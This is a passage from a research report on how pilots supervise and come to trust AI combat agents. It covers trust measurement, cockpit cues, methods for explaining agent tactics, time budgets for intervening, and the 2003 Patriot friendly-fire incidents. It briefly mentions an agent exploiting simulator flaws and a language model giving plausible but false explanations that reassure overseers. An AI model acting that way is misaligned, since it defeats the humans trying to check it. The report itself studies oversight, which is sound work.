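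In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) nevertheless cite this work, which Scielzo co-authored, as having verified that gaze is a viable indicator of trust. In their own study they measured heart rate, but lost much of the data through experimenter error and because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. Pilots' heart rates changed slightly more around the moments when they learned whether the system had been right. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to reveal one pilot's trust at one moment.

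A US Army laboratory has been more sceptical of physiological measures. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) summarises a 2023 review by Ranes and others that rated behavioural measures most highly. The physiological measures that the review found suitable for aviation all reflected arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A dogfight would be stressful even with a perfect agent, so stress is an especially poor measure of trust there.

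Pilots' answers to trust questionnaires don't always match their behavior. Ranes and colleagues had 17 Army aviators do four computer tasks at once: monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two. They filled in one trust questionnaire before the trials and another after each trial. Those who scored higher on the first tended to score higher on the second, but neither score predicted how much they used the automation.

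The task and the aviator's workload were better predictors. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When the system prompted them to use automation, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high. Using automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept monitoring the automation.

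The aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. By Taylor's test, this could be reasonable rather than poorly calibrated. If a busy aviator would succeed at a task only 60% of the time by hand, using the automation is the right choice at both levels. Ranes and colleagues similarly suggest that the aviators may have found both levels good enough. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of reliability on use, because it had only 17 people and tested a narrow range of reliability. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that pilots' reported trust in an agent predicts whether they will leave it switched on, or that leaving it on shows trust.

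Questionnaires can mislead researchers about who is likely to miss automation failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One possible explanation is that people who trust more readily are also better at adjusting their trust.

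### How trust changes with experience

In their main experiment, Scielzo and Lin put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant used a tablet to direct four simulated CCAs against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, they had to decide whether each of five radar contacts was a real target or a decoy. The system gave a confidence score for each contact, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also inspect each CCA's sensor data. After each decision, participants saw a message showing whether they had been right.

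Participants rated their trust throughout on a scale from 1 to 5. Mean trust was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were mostly good and 2.37 where they were mostly bad. Trust therefore followed the system's accuracy when participants got quick and reliable feedback, but a pilot watching an unfamiliar manoeuvre won't be told half a minute later whether it was the right one.

Early recommendations seemed to affect trust the most. In one mission the system gave three good recommendations and then two bad ones, and in another it gave three bad and then two good. Trust was higher in the mission that started well, and Scielzo and Lin found that it did not change significantly when the accuracy switched. They concluded that early accuracy sets the level of trust for the rest of a mission, though each new mission seemed to reset it.

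There are two reasons for caution about the anchoring result. The mission that started well also had more good recommendations in total, which could explain some of the difference. The paper also describes the missions inconsistently. Its design summary lists the third mission as inaccurate throughout and the fourth as accurate for the first two contacts, but its analysis reverses the two. The conclusion depends on the version in the analysis being correct.

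If anchoring is real, it would be a problem for pilots whose agents often change. A pilot might try a new software version in a few easy engagements, come to trust it, and then fail to lower that trust when an enemy jams the agent's radar. In Lee and See's terms, the pilot's trust would have low temporal specificity, meaning that it would not keep up with changes in the agent's capability.

A pilot who directs several drones might also trust all of them less after one makes a mistake. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, or contagion, and a 2009 study by Keller and Rice found evidence of it. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper proposed testing for it in experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot would monitor four drones in six simulated missions. In four of the missions, one drone would fall behind in the formation and then correct itself. The pilot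 would have 20 seconds to report the error before a controller pointed it out, and at the end would choose one drone to attack a valuable ground target.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment with 13 pilots and a group of drones, one of which was unreliable. The pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone, but its unreliability didn't significantly reduce their trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no significant difference either. An experiment with 13 people can easily miss a real effect, and Joseph Lyons, the US Air Force scientist who led the study, cautioned that the sample was small and that other researchers need to replicate the result.

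Even if fighter pilots are immune to the pull-down effect, that isn't always desirable. If one of four drones falls behind because its engine is weak, the pilot has little reason to trust the other three less. If it falls behind because of its policy, the others may be running identical copies and could do the same in the same situation, so the pilot should trust all four less in that situation. To decide whether to trust the others less, the pilot has to know what caused the fault, and can't learn that from a better sense of how much they trust each drone.

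Trust also changes over the course of a single flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a small two-seat aeroplane fitted with software from the Canadian company Ribbit. Two test pilots and three engineers went through cockpit videos and flight data and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each point, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust below which a pilot intervenes rather than leaving the software in control.

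The threshold was low on the ground, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. Around take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the software flew more precisely and comfortably than the pilot. While taxiing, the pilots sometimes took over out of impatience because the software accelerated and braked too gently for them. Their trust had hardly changed, so it would be wrong to count every disengagement as distrust.

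These estimates come from five people remembering how they had felt, sometimes years later, and most of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the software. The general pattern is still plausible, though, and it makes it harder to find one correct level of trust. A pilot can reasonably leave the same software alone at 5,000 feet and be ready to override it just above the runway, where a mistake is worse and leaves less time to recover.

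### SoarTech's cockpit cues

Okamura and Yamada's research suggested that warning people when their trust is wrong can help. They compared four kinds of cue, and people calibrated their trust better with any of them than with none. They recommended showing a cue only when trust needs correcting. McGuirl and Sarter had also improved calibration in 2006, but with a display that continuously showed a system's confidence and how it had changed.

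Taylor's team drew on both studies, interviews with pilots and existing cockpit displays to design three cues for a dogfight. The team built the cues in virtual reality as part of a head-mounted display that already showed speed, altitude, heading and nearby aircraft, which left little room for more.

| Cue | What the pilot would see or hear | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Situation indicator | Whether the aircraft is on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and the trend | The agent |
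| Win estimate | The chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, such as 75% | A separate assessor |
| Manoeuvre warning | The direction and strength of a coming manoeuvre, with a voice alert for high g-forces | A prediction of the agent's next moves |

Pilots found the situation indicator useful, although some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. This preference matches Okamura and Yamada's advice. The indicator can also help a pilot notice a disagreement with the agent. If the pilot believes they are about to be shot at and the indicator shows "offensive", either the pilot or the agent is wrong about the situation.

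The win estimate proved hard to calculate. Taylor concluded that it would have to be reliable to be useful, and would probably have to combine the agent's assessment of itself with an outsider's. An agent's own confidence can't be enough because it can be misplaced, as KataGo's was. An outside assessor needs a record of similar fights. About 290 fights are needed to confirm a displayed 75% chance of winning to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A simulator can supply that many, but each new version of the agent needs a new set. If the agent has never faced a situation before, someone has to decide which fights count as similar.

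A 30-second horizon also causes a problem with unfamiliar tactics. An agent might accept a worse position for 40 seconds to set up a better attack. The win estimate would fall as the manoeuvre began, and the pilot might cancel it just before the better attack became possible. A longer horizon would avoid this, but the outcome would be harder to predict because the opponent would have more time to do something unexpected.

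The manoeuvre warning would do the most to help a pilot anticipate the agent, but it wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated the display. The team expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where pilots feel the g-forces. The crew whose agent rolled right and pushed during Have Remy would have welcomed the warning, although it could have shown them only what the agent was about to do, not whether the turn made sense.

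Such a warning is difficult to provide because agents keep changing their plans. They often reassess the fight several times a second, but a person needs the display to stay still long enough to read it. The selector in Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent could switch policies ten times a second, so a warning two seconds ahead would have required predicting 20 of its choices. Designers can make the display change more slowly, but then it may show a plan the agent has already dropped.

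All three cues depend on the agent's developer supplying useful and reliable data, and Taylor found that not all agents produce equivalent data. This will be a problem for an air force that buys mission software from several companies and expects aircraft to switch between their products. The cues must also sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the agent, which Taylor calls counterintuitive. A company may be reluctant to supply data that could lead a customer to switch off its product.

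### Trust without understanding

None of these studies reports testing whether pilots understood an unfamiliar tactic. When researchers deliberately introduced errors, they mostly chose ones that participants could recognise or would soon hear about, such as a drone that falls behind, a decoy labelled as a target or a path through a no-fly zone. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) likewise concerns software with one well-known function. The dogfight experiments come closer to such a test, but they measured how pilots watched the agent, how hard the pilots worked and how much they trusted it.

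The closest example to a strange manoeuvre comes from the Ribbit flights. To learn how the aeroplane responds to its controls, the crew had to rock it back and forth at increasing speed, either by hand or with the software. The pilots knew what these movements were for and that the software could make them more precisely, but they still accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves. Understanding a manoeuvre evidently doesn't guarantee that a pilot will trust the software to fly it.

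A pilot can also trust an agent the right amount without understanding it. A pilot who has read that an agent wins 75% of its fights in certain conditions can give 75% as their estimate and score perfectly on P_trust. An experimenter could test understanding separately by pausing a simulated fight as the agent begins an unfamiliar manoeuvre. The pilot would estimate the agent's chance of winning, then say where the agent will be in ten seconds and how the opponent could defeat the manoeuvre. A pilot who had just memorised the win rate could answer only the first question.

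## Explaining an agent's tactics to pilots

A pilot can know how often an agent wins without knowing why it has just turned away from a target. Researchers have developed several ways to explain what trained agents do, and some have tried them on air combat. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed these methods and adapted several to simulated fights, hoping to link the agents' tactics to reasoning that people can follow.

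An explanation can make people happier with an agent without helping them supervise it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that had separate hypotheses about whether explanations help people find the cause of an agent's failure, make them more satisfied, raise their trust and reduce their mental effort. Of these, only finding the cause is directly useful for oversight. An explanation helps supervisors if they predict the agent's next action or spot its errors better with it than without it.

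*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two tests of explanations that have right answers. In one, a person sees a situation and an explanation, then picks the agent's next action from a list. In the other, they say what the agent is trying to achieve. Sub-goals, such as getting behind an opponent before shooting, are harder to test because nobody has an objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal.

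Prediction scores also depend on how many possible actions there are. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a task with 4 possible actions to one with 144. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the first task and 0.7% in the second. A test for pilots should measure how far off their predictions were, because a pilot who expects a 40-degree turn and sees a 30-degree one has predicted well enough for most purposes.

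### Which inputs mattered

Attribution methods estimate how much each of an agent's inputs contributed to an action. The simplest method is to change one input, such as a missile warning, run the network again and see how much the output changes. If the input is an image or a map, the software can colour the parts that mattered most to produce a saliency map.

Inputs often work together, so changing one at a time can be misleading. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Suppose an agent turns away from a fight 10% of the time when neither the missile warning nor the enemy's distance is revealed to it, 60% when only the warning is revealed, 20% when only the distance is, and 90% when both are. The warning adds 50 percentage points if revealed first and 70 if revealed second, for an average of 60. The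 distance adds 10 or 30, for an average of 20. Together they account for the whole rise of 80 points, and the pilot would see "missile warning 60, distance 20". With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software has to estimate the averages.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain what the agent does, what results from it, and what someone predicts will result. A display for pilots would have to make clear which of these it is explaining, because the enemy's remaining fuel, for example, might greatly affect who wins but hardly affect which way the agent turns.

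Even a correct list of inputs doesn't show how the agent used them. "Missile warning" would top the list whether the turn was a good way to evade a missile or exploited a flaw in the simulated missile. Attribution can also highlight an effect instead of a cause. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this in a video game where the agent earns points for filling holes in the ground. One saliency map for those points highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the agent has scored.

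Saliency maps don't reliably help people predict what an agent will do, either. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people who saw them got 58.0% of predictions right on the harder of two tasks, while people who saw ordinary screenshots got 56.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

Some agents choose actions by estimating the total future reward that each would bring, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. If the developers divide the reward into named parts, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each part c, and the estimates add up:

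Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent picks the action with the highest total score, and the pilot can see how much each part of the score contributed. In an invented example, a pilot expects a drone to turn left towards an enemy fighter, but it turns right and flies away.

| | Destroy the target | Avoid being shot down | Keep radar on the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, as the pilot expected | 4.0 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
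| Turn right, as the drone did | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Right minus left | −1.5 | +3.0 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

The drone gave up 2.3 points of attack and radar coverage to avoid 3.0 points of expected losses. This explains the turn, and the pilot now knows to check whether the left side is really so dangerous. If the true figure for being shot down on the left is −2.5 instead of −3.5, turning left is worth 2.5 points and the drone made a mistake. The bars would look the same, because they show the agent's estimates, whether or not those are correct.

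The names of the reward components are also informative. A crew looking at the reward breakdown for a nauseating outside turn like the one in Have Remy might notice that it has no bar for discomfort.

*Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) applied reward splitting to a simulated dogfight. The agent earned rewards for pointing at its opponent, being behind it and keeping a suitable distance, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It chose from nine combinations of speed and heading changes. At one moment, with the opponent in front and within firing range, the agent slowed down and turned right. Its reward estimates indicated that this would keep it pointed at the opponent and behind it. But the estimates for the other actions were almost as high, even for speeding up, which the researchers thought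 would put the agent in front of its opponent.

The estimates also jumped from one moment to the next, which made them hard to follow during a fight. Saldiran and colleagues therefore averaged them over regions of the fight, which they called offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on. In one defensive region, the reward for pointing at the opponent dominated, whereas a human might have cared more about getting behind it. A colour-coded map showed how the balance between rewards shifted with the angles and distance between the aircraft.

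The most useful finding came from two fights that began as mirror images. In one, the agent turned towards the target and closed in. In the other, it made the mirror-image turn but then failed to catch up. Splitting the reward into its components showed why. The reward for being behind the opponent favoured slowing down, while the reward for distance favoured speeding up. An auditor can tell that something is wrong when an agent can chase a target in one direction but not the other, even without knowing the best tactic.

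Saldiran and colleagues demonstrated the method on their own simulations and did not test whether it helped pilots. They also simplified the fight from three dimensions to two to make it easier to explain. They point out that most air combat research uses policy-based training, which usually offers no such explanation for behaviour across a whole fight. Splitting the reward need not make an agent worse, though. In a simulated motorway task, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that an agent with a split reward earned about as much reward as an agent without one.

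### Testing maps and bars on people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of explanation on 124 people with no AI training. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each step. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, bars showing the reward split, both, or neither.

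People who saw both explanations described how the agent worked significantly better than people who saw neither. But no group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, and when the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. An unfamiliar tactic is also a counter-intuitive choice. On three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some of those with both had tried to take account of everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule that happened to work.

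But the bars did help eight participants notice a fault that no one without the bars noticed. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its estimates while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the estimates didn't yet reflect its finished policy. The explanations are more promising for auditors than for wingmen, because they had some success in helping people spot errors but failed to help them make predictions.

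### Fitting a readable tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. For example, if there is a missile warning and the enemy is within ten miles, the answer might be to turn away. Software can fit a tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, so people can read the tree instead of the agent's neural network.

Saldiran and colleagues note that a decision tree large enough to match a network's performance may no longer be readable. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 endings, while one 15 deep can have 32,768. A smaller tree will sometimes be wrong about what the agent does, and its average accuracy doesn't show where. If 2% of an agent's manoeuvres are faulty, a tree that matches the agent 98% of the time could be wrong about every one of them.

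In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to the behavior of agents in a simulated search and rescue. They then found the branch that led to an agent's current action and had a language model describe that branch in plain words. In a test with 29 people, participants who read one of these explanations had about four times the odds of predicting the agent's next action as they did with no explanation. Their odds were not significantly different from those with a human expert's explanation. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people anticipate an agent, although the participants were university students watching a simple grid.

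Participants made much worse predictions when they got the tree's rules in a fixed template than when they got the language model's wording of them. They also did much worse with explanations that the language model had based on examples of past behaviour. The size of the gap suggests that these weaker explanations were worse than no explanation.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, used trees differently. Their tree describes what makes a flight good, not what the agent will do. An evaluator looks at pairs of simulated fast-jet flights and says which is better. If G₁ and G₂ are the total scores of two flights, the method assumes that the evaluator prefers the second with probability

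1 / (1 + e^((G₁ − G₂)/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone evaluator. From these choices, the software builds a tree out of 30 features such as distance, roll and altitude, then uses it as the reward for training an agent. An instructor could follow the branches to see why a flight scored badly, whoever or whatever flew it.

Bewley and colleagues tried this on three tasks, which were following another jet, chasing an erratic one and approaching a runway. The trees were competitive with neural networks that did the same job. The researchers used formulas in place of pilots' preferences because collecting real ones would have been costly. The formula for the chase, for instance, favoured staying 20 units behind and deducted 100 points for flying too low. Real pilots might disagree with each other about such trade-offs. The agent is still a neural network, so the tree shows what it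 learned to aim for but not why it made a particular move, such as banking right.

Developers can instead build a readable tree of expert rules into the agent from the start. Dantas and colleagues trained agents that work within such a tree, so an observer can tell whether a turn came from the branch for threats or from the learned policy for engagements, and only the learned policy still needs explaining.

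### Contrasts with the expected manoeuvre

Pilots who see a strange turn usually want to know why the agent made it instead of the move they expected. A contrastive explanation, like the one in the last row of the drone example, answers this question. It can be as short as "Left rejected: missile risk."

An explanation of why the agent chose one maneuver over another has to address the maneuver the pilot expected. The pilot can describe that maneuver in a debriefing. In flight, the software would have to use a default, such as the standard turn from the training manual, and its explanation would sometimes not address what the pilot wanted to know.

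An explanation that compares the agent's manoeuvre with one it did not fly has to estimate what would have happened after the alternative. The agent's own estimates may be wrong, and a simulator may have the same flaw that produced a bad tactic. A comparison based on either could make a faulty turn look well justified.

### Showing the planned path

Showing pilots the aircraft's planned path seems to suit them best, since it gives them the prediction they need. Anyone who sees the path will automatically pass a test that asks for the aircraft's next action, so researchers have to check whether people can use the path to spot errors.

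*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of such a display with air traffic controllers, who thought aloud while two agents directed simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, followed rules and showed which other aircraft it treated as relevant to the one it was directing. The other, Falcon, calculated the best joint plan for all the aircraft and also drew their planned paths.

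The controllers could use this information to spot mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the faster one was catching up at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate it would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the required separation. In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that should have been back on its own route, and the controllers could see the error but not the reason for it.

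They found Falcon harder to interpret, even though it showed more. One commented that its display was "a lot to interpret" and that there were "pluses and minuses to both". The findings are preliminary. The controllers always had the displays, so the study can't show how many errors they would have noticed without them.

The controllers judged both agents by the standards of good controlling, and often found that they fell short. Judging an agent this way works when it does a familiar job in a familiar way. But a pilot who judges a new tactic by normal practice will rate it lower for being different, even if it is better.

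Falcon also had a planned path that could be drawn. Many combat agents choose the next action from the current situation and never store a path. Software can simulate the agent a few seconds ahead, as a cockpit cue like SoarTech's manoeuvre warning requires, but the simulation depends on a guess about what the enemy will do. Airliners are much easier to predict because they follow instructions.

### The US Army's transparency experiment

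More information can also distract people from the rest of their work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 Army aviators four computer tasks to do at once, with software that could take over some of the tasks. In half of the ten-minute sessions, an extra panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the levels at which the software would suggest or make a change. The software either asked before taking over a task or took it over without asking.

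Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload, made aviators less aware of what was going on, and did not significantly raise trust. They recommend hiding such information by default during busy phases of flight and showing it on request.

The report's averages fit this conclusion poorly. Aviators rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. The researchers also paused the sessions to ask questions, some about what would happen next. On these, aviators averaged 0.54 with the panel and 0.36 without it when the software asked first, and 0.72 and 0.21 when it didn't. Yet the summary states that they anticipated better without the panel. The averages for multitasking and system monitoring also appear to favour the panel, although the report concludes that it harmed both. Aviators also averaged slightly higher with the panel on questions about the current state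 of the tasks. They did better without it only on questions that tested a broader understanding, such as which tasks the software had recently handled. On those, they averaged 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it when the software asked first, and 0.70 and 0.57 when it didn't.

Until someone resolves these contradictions, the experiment is weak evidence that transparency harms pilots. It showed more clearly that aviators understood the situation better when the software asked before taking over. The panel also explained when the software would take a task, but not why it performed the task as it did, so even a consistent result would reveal little about explaining tactics.

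### Explanations that persuade

An explanation is an argument for what the AI did, and people may accept it whether or not the AI was right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with about 100 online workers in each condition. They judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Everyone who got AI advice saw the AI's confidence in it, and some also saw an explanation.

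The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation for its answer. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were obvious and people had learned from them to be wary. A pilot facing an unfamiliar tactic doesn't have such obvious mistakes to learn from.

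People still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by an expert found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group that saw explanations was not significantly more accurate.

In the earlier example of strange manoeuvres, the pilot questioned 16 of the 20 faulty manoeuvres and 196 of the 980 sound ones. If explanations made the pilot half as likely to question either kind, the pilot would question 8 faulty manoeuvres and 98 sound ones. False alarms would halve, and the pilot would probably report that the explanations helped. But the chance that a questioned manoeuvre was faulty would still be 7.5%, and the number of faulty manoeuvres that went unquestioned would rise from 4 to 12.

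The researchers also tried giving people arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This design does not help when the AI is confidently wrong, as KataGo was when it lost its ring-shaped groups.

### Explanations that are plausible but wrong

An explanation can be convincing but have nothing to do with how the agent chose. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used GPT-4, a language model, to explain an agent that explored every room before clearing any rubble. At some moments, an agent that cleared rubble straight away would have taken the same next step. Without a decision tree to work from, GPT-4 described the agent as a rescuer and got almost none of the explanations for these moments right. With the tree, it identified the strategy correctly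 90% of the time.

The same error could easily occur in air combat. A language model trained on many texts about fighter tactics could describe an odd turn as a textbook missile defence, because that is the usual reason for turning, when the agent is exploiting a quirk of the simulator. The explanation would then reassure the pilot about a manoeuvre that should make them suspicious.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of some other agent.

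Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made after the fact may not reflect the real decision process, but argue that they need only be accurate enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people have about what their pets want. This defence is reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour but much weaker for an audit, which is meant to find the situations where such explanations fail.

Auditors can check an explanation by changing the factor it cites. If the drone supposedly turned right because of a missile, they can replay the recorded situation in a simulator without the missile. If the drone still turns right, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it turns left, the missile affected the choice, although turning right may still have been a mistake.

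### What fits in a cockpit and what has to wait

Most of this research gave people far more time than a pilot has. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each one after that, and participants who received both kinds of explanation still ran out of time 17 times. People took about 17 seconds even to judge a beer review. An explanation used during a manoeuvre would have to be much shorter than those in these experiments, and each method loses something when its explanations are shortened.

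| Method | What could fit in the cockpit | What has to wait for the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The most important one, such as "missile warning" | How the inputs worked together |
| Reward split | The largest part, such as "avoid being shot down" | The bars for each alternative, and maps of whole fights |
| Decision tree | The last rule on the branch | Where the tree and the agent disagree |
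| Contrast | One reason for rejecting the usual turn | A simulation of both manoeuvres |
| Planned path | A line on the map | A comparison with the path actually flown |

The short versions give the pilot something to act on but little to check it with. "Missile warning" lets a pilot look for a missile, but it doesn't show whether turning right was a good response. The longer versions might show this.

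Pilots could still benefit in flight from explanations they studied on the ground. A pilot who has spent an hour with maps of an agent's priorities may need only the words "avoid being shot down" to guess roughly where it will go next. Researchers could test this by having pilots predict the agent's manoeuvres, including counterintuitive ones, in a simulator some days after the lesson. They would have to repeat the test when the software changes, because a map of the old version's priorities could make pilots confident in wrong predictions.

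## How much supervision the available seconds allow

Glancing at the words "avoid being shot down" on a display uses some of the time a pilot has to stop a bad turn. The pilot must then work out where the turn will lead, decide whether to cancel it, and give the command, and the aircraft needs time to respond. If this takes longer than the time left before the harm becomes unavoidable, the pilot is only nominally on the loop.

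### A time budget for a head-on pass

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives a time budget totaling 12.5 seconds for a pilot to avoid another aircraft. The figures come from US Navy safety data, which the agency took from a Canadian accident report. The right-hand column below is an invented budget for a fighter pilot who is already watching the other aircraft and expects to have to turn.

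| Step | FAA's figure (seconds) | Alert fighter pilot, invented (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 | 0 |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 | 0 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 | 3.4 |

Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. A gap of 3 nautical miles closes in 12 seconds, and a gap of 1 nautical mile in 4. By the FAA's figures, a pilot has to spot the other aircraft from just over 3 nautical miles away to avoid it. The alert fighter pilot could spot it at about 0.85 nautical miles and still avoid it.

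The FAA's 12.5-second estimate assumes a pilot who doesn't know the other aircraft is there, so it greatly overstates the time a fighter pilot in a fight would need. Training and alertness can shorten every step before the hand moves, a total of 10.1 seconds, but they do much less to shorten the last two seconds, which depend mainly on the aircraft.

Alertness also helps less when a safety pilot has to judge whether an agent is flying competently. Suppose the pilot watches an agent fly the attack Falco used most in the AlphaDogfight Trials at these speeds. Falco could score hits only within 3,000 feet, about two seconds before a collision at this speed, but even an alert pilot has to start acting 3.4 seconds before one. At that point the pilot can't tell whether the agent will swerve in time or crash, and so must either forbid all such passes or accept them all.

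A pilot flying beside a drone may have even less time, since a 5 g turn can close a 500-foot gap in about two and a half seconds. According to the FAA's figures, moving the controls and waiting for the aircraft to respond takes 2.4 seconds. That leaves almost no time to think, which is a good reason to have automatic collision avoidance. A pilot who was reading a cockpit display also needs one or two seconds to refocus on something outside.

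Beyond visual range, two aircraft 60 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots take four minutes to meet. Missiles force decisions sooner, but the pilot may still have time to think and to ask somebody else. However, extra time won't help the pilot tell whether a symbol on the display is a fighter, an airliner or a false radar return unless new information arrives.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

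The US Army's Patriot air defence system showed that a minute can allow little human supervision. In its semi-automatic mode, a human must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit by mistake.

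On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

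The Patriot crew had followed their rules, and the British inquiry listed those rules among the causes. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile because its descent matched criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

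The Patriot crew had almost five times the FAA's 12.5 seconds, but they had no independent source to check the symbol against. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would have helped only because the Tornado was about to fly in a way that a missile wouldn't.

US commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing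 the pilot. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database gives US Central Command's slightly different account, in which both the battery and the coordination centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

The official findings differed on what was at fault. Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cited twelve years of training that had focused on ballistic missiles and let crews' skills in keeping track of aircraft decline. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing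 targets. The board also thought that the US had deployed too many batteries, according to MIT Technology Review. It still judged Patriot a "substantial success" for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth.

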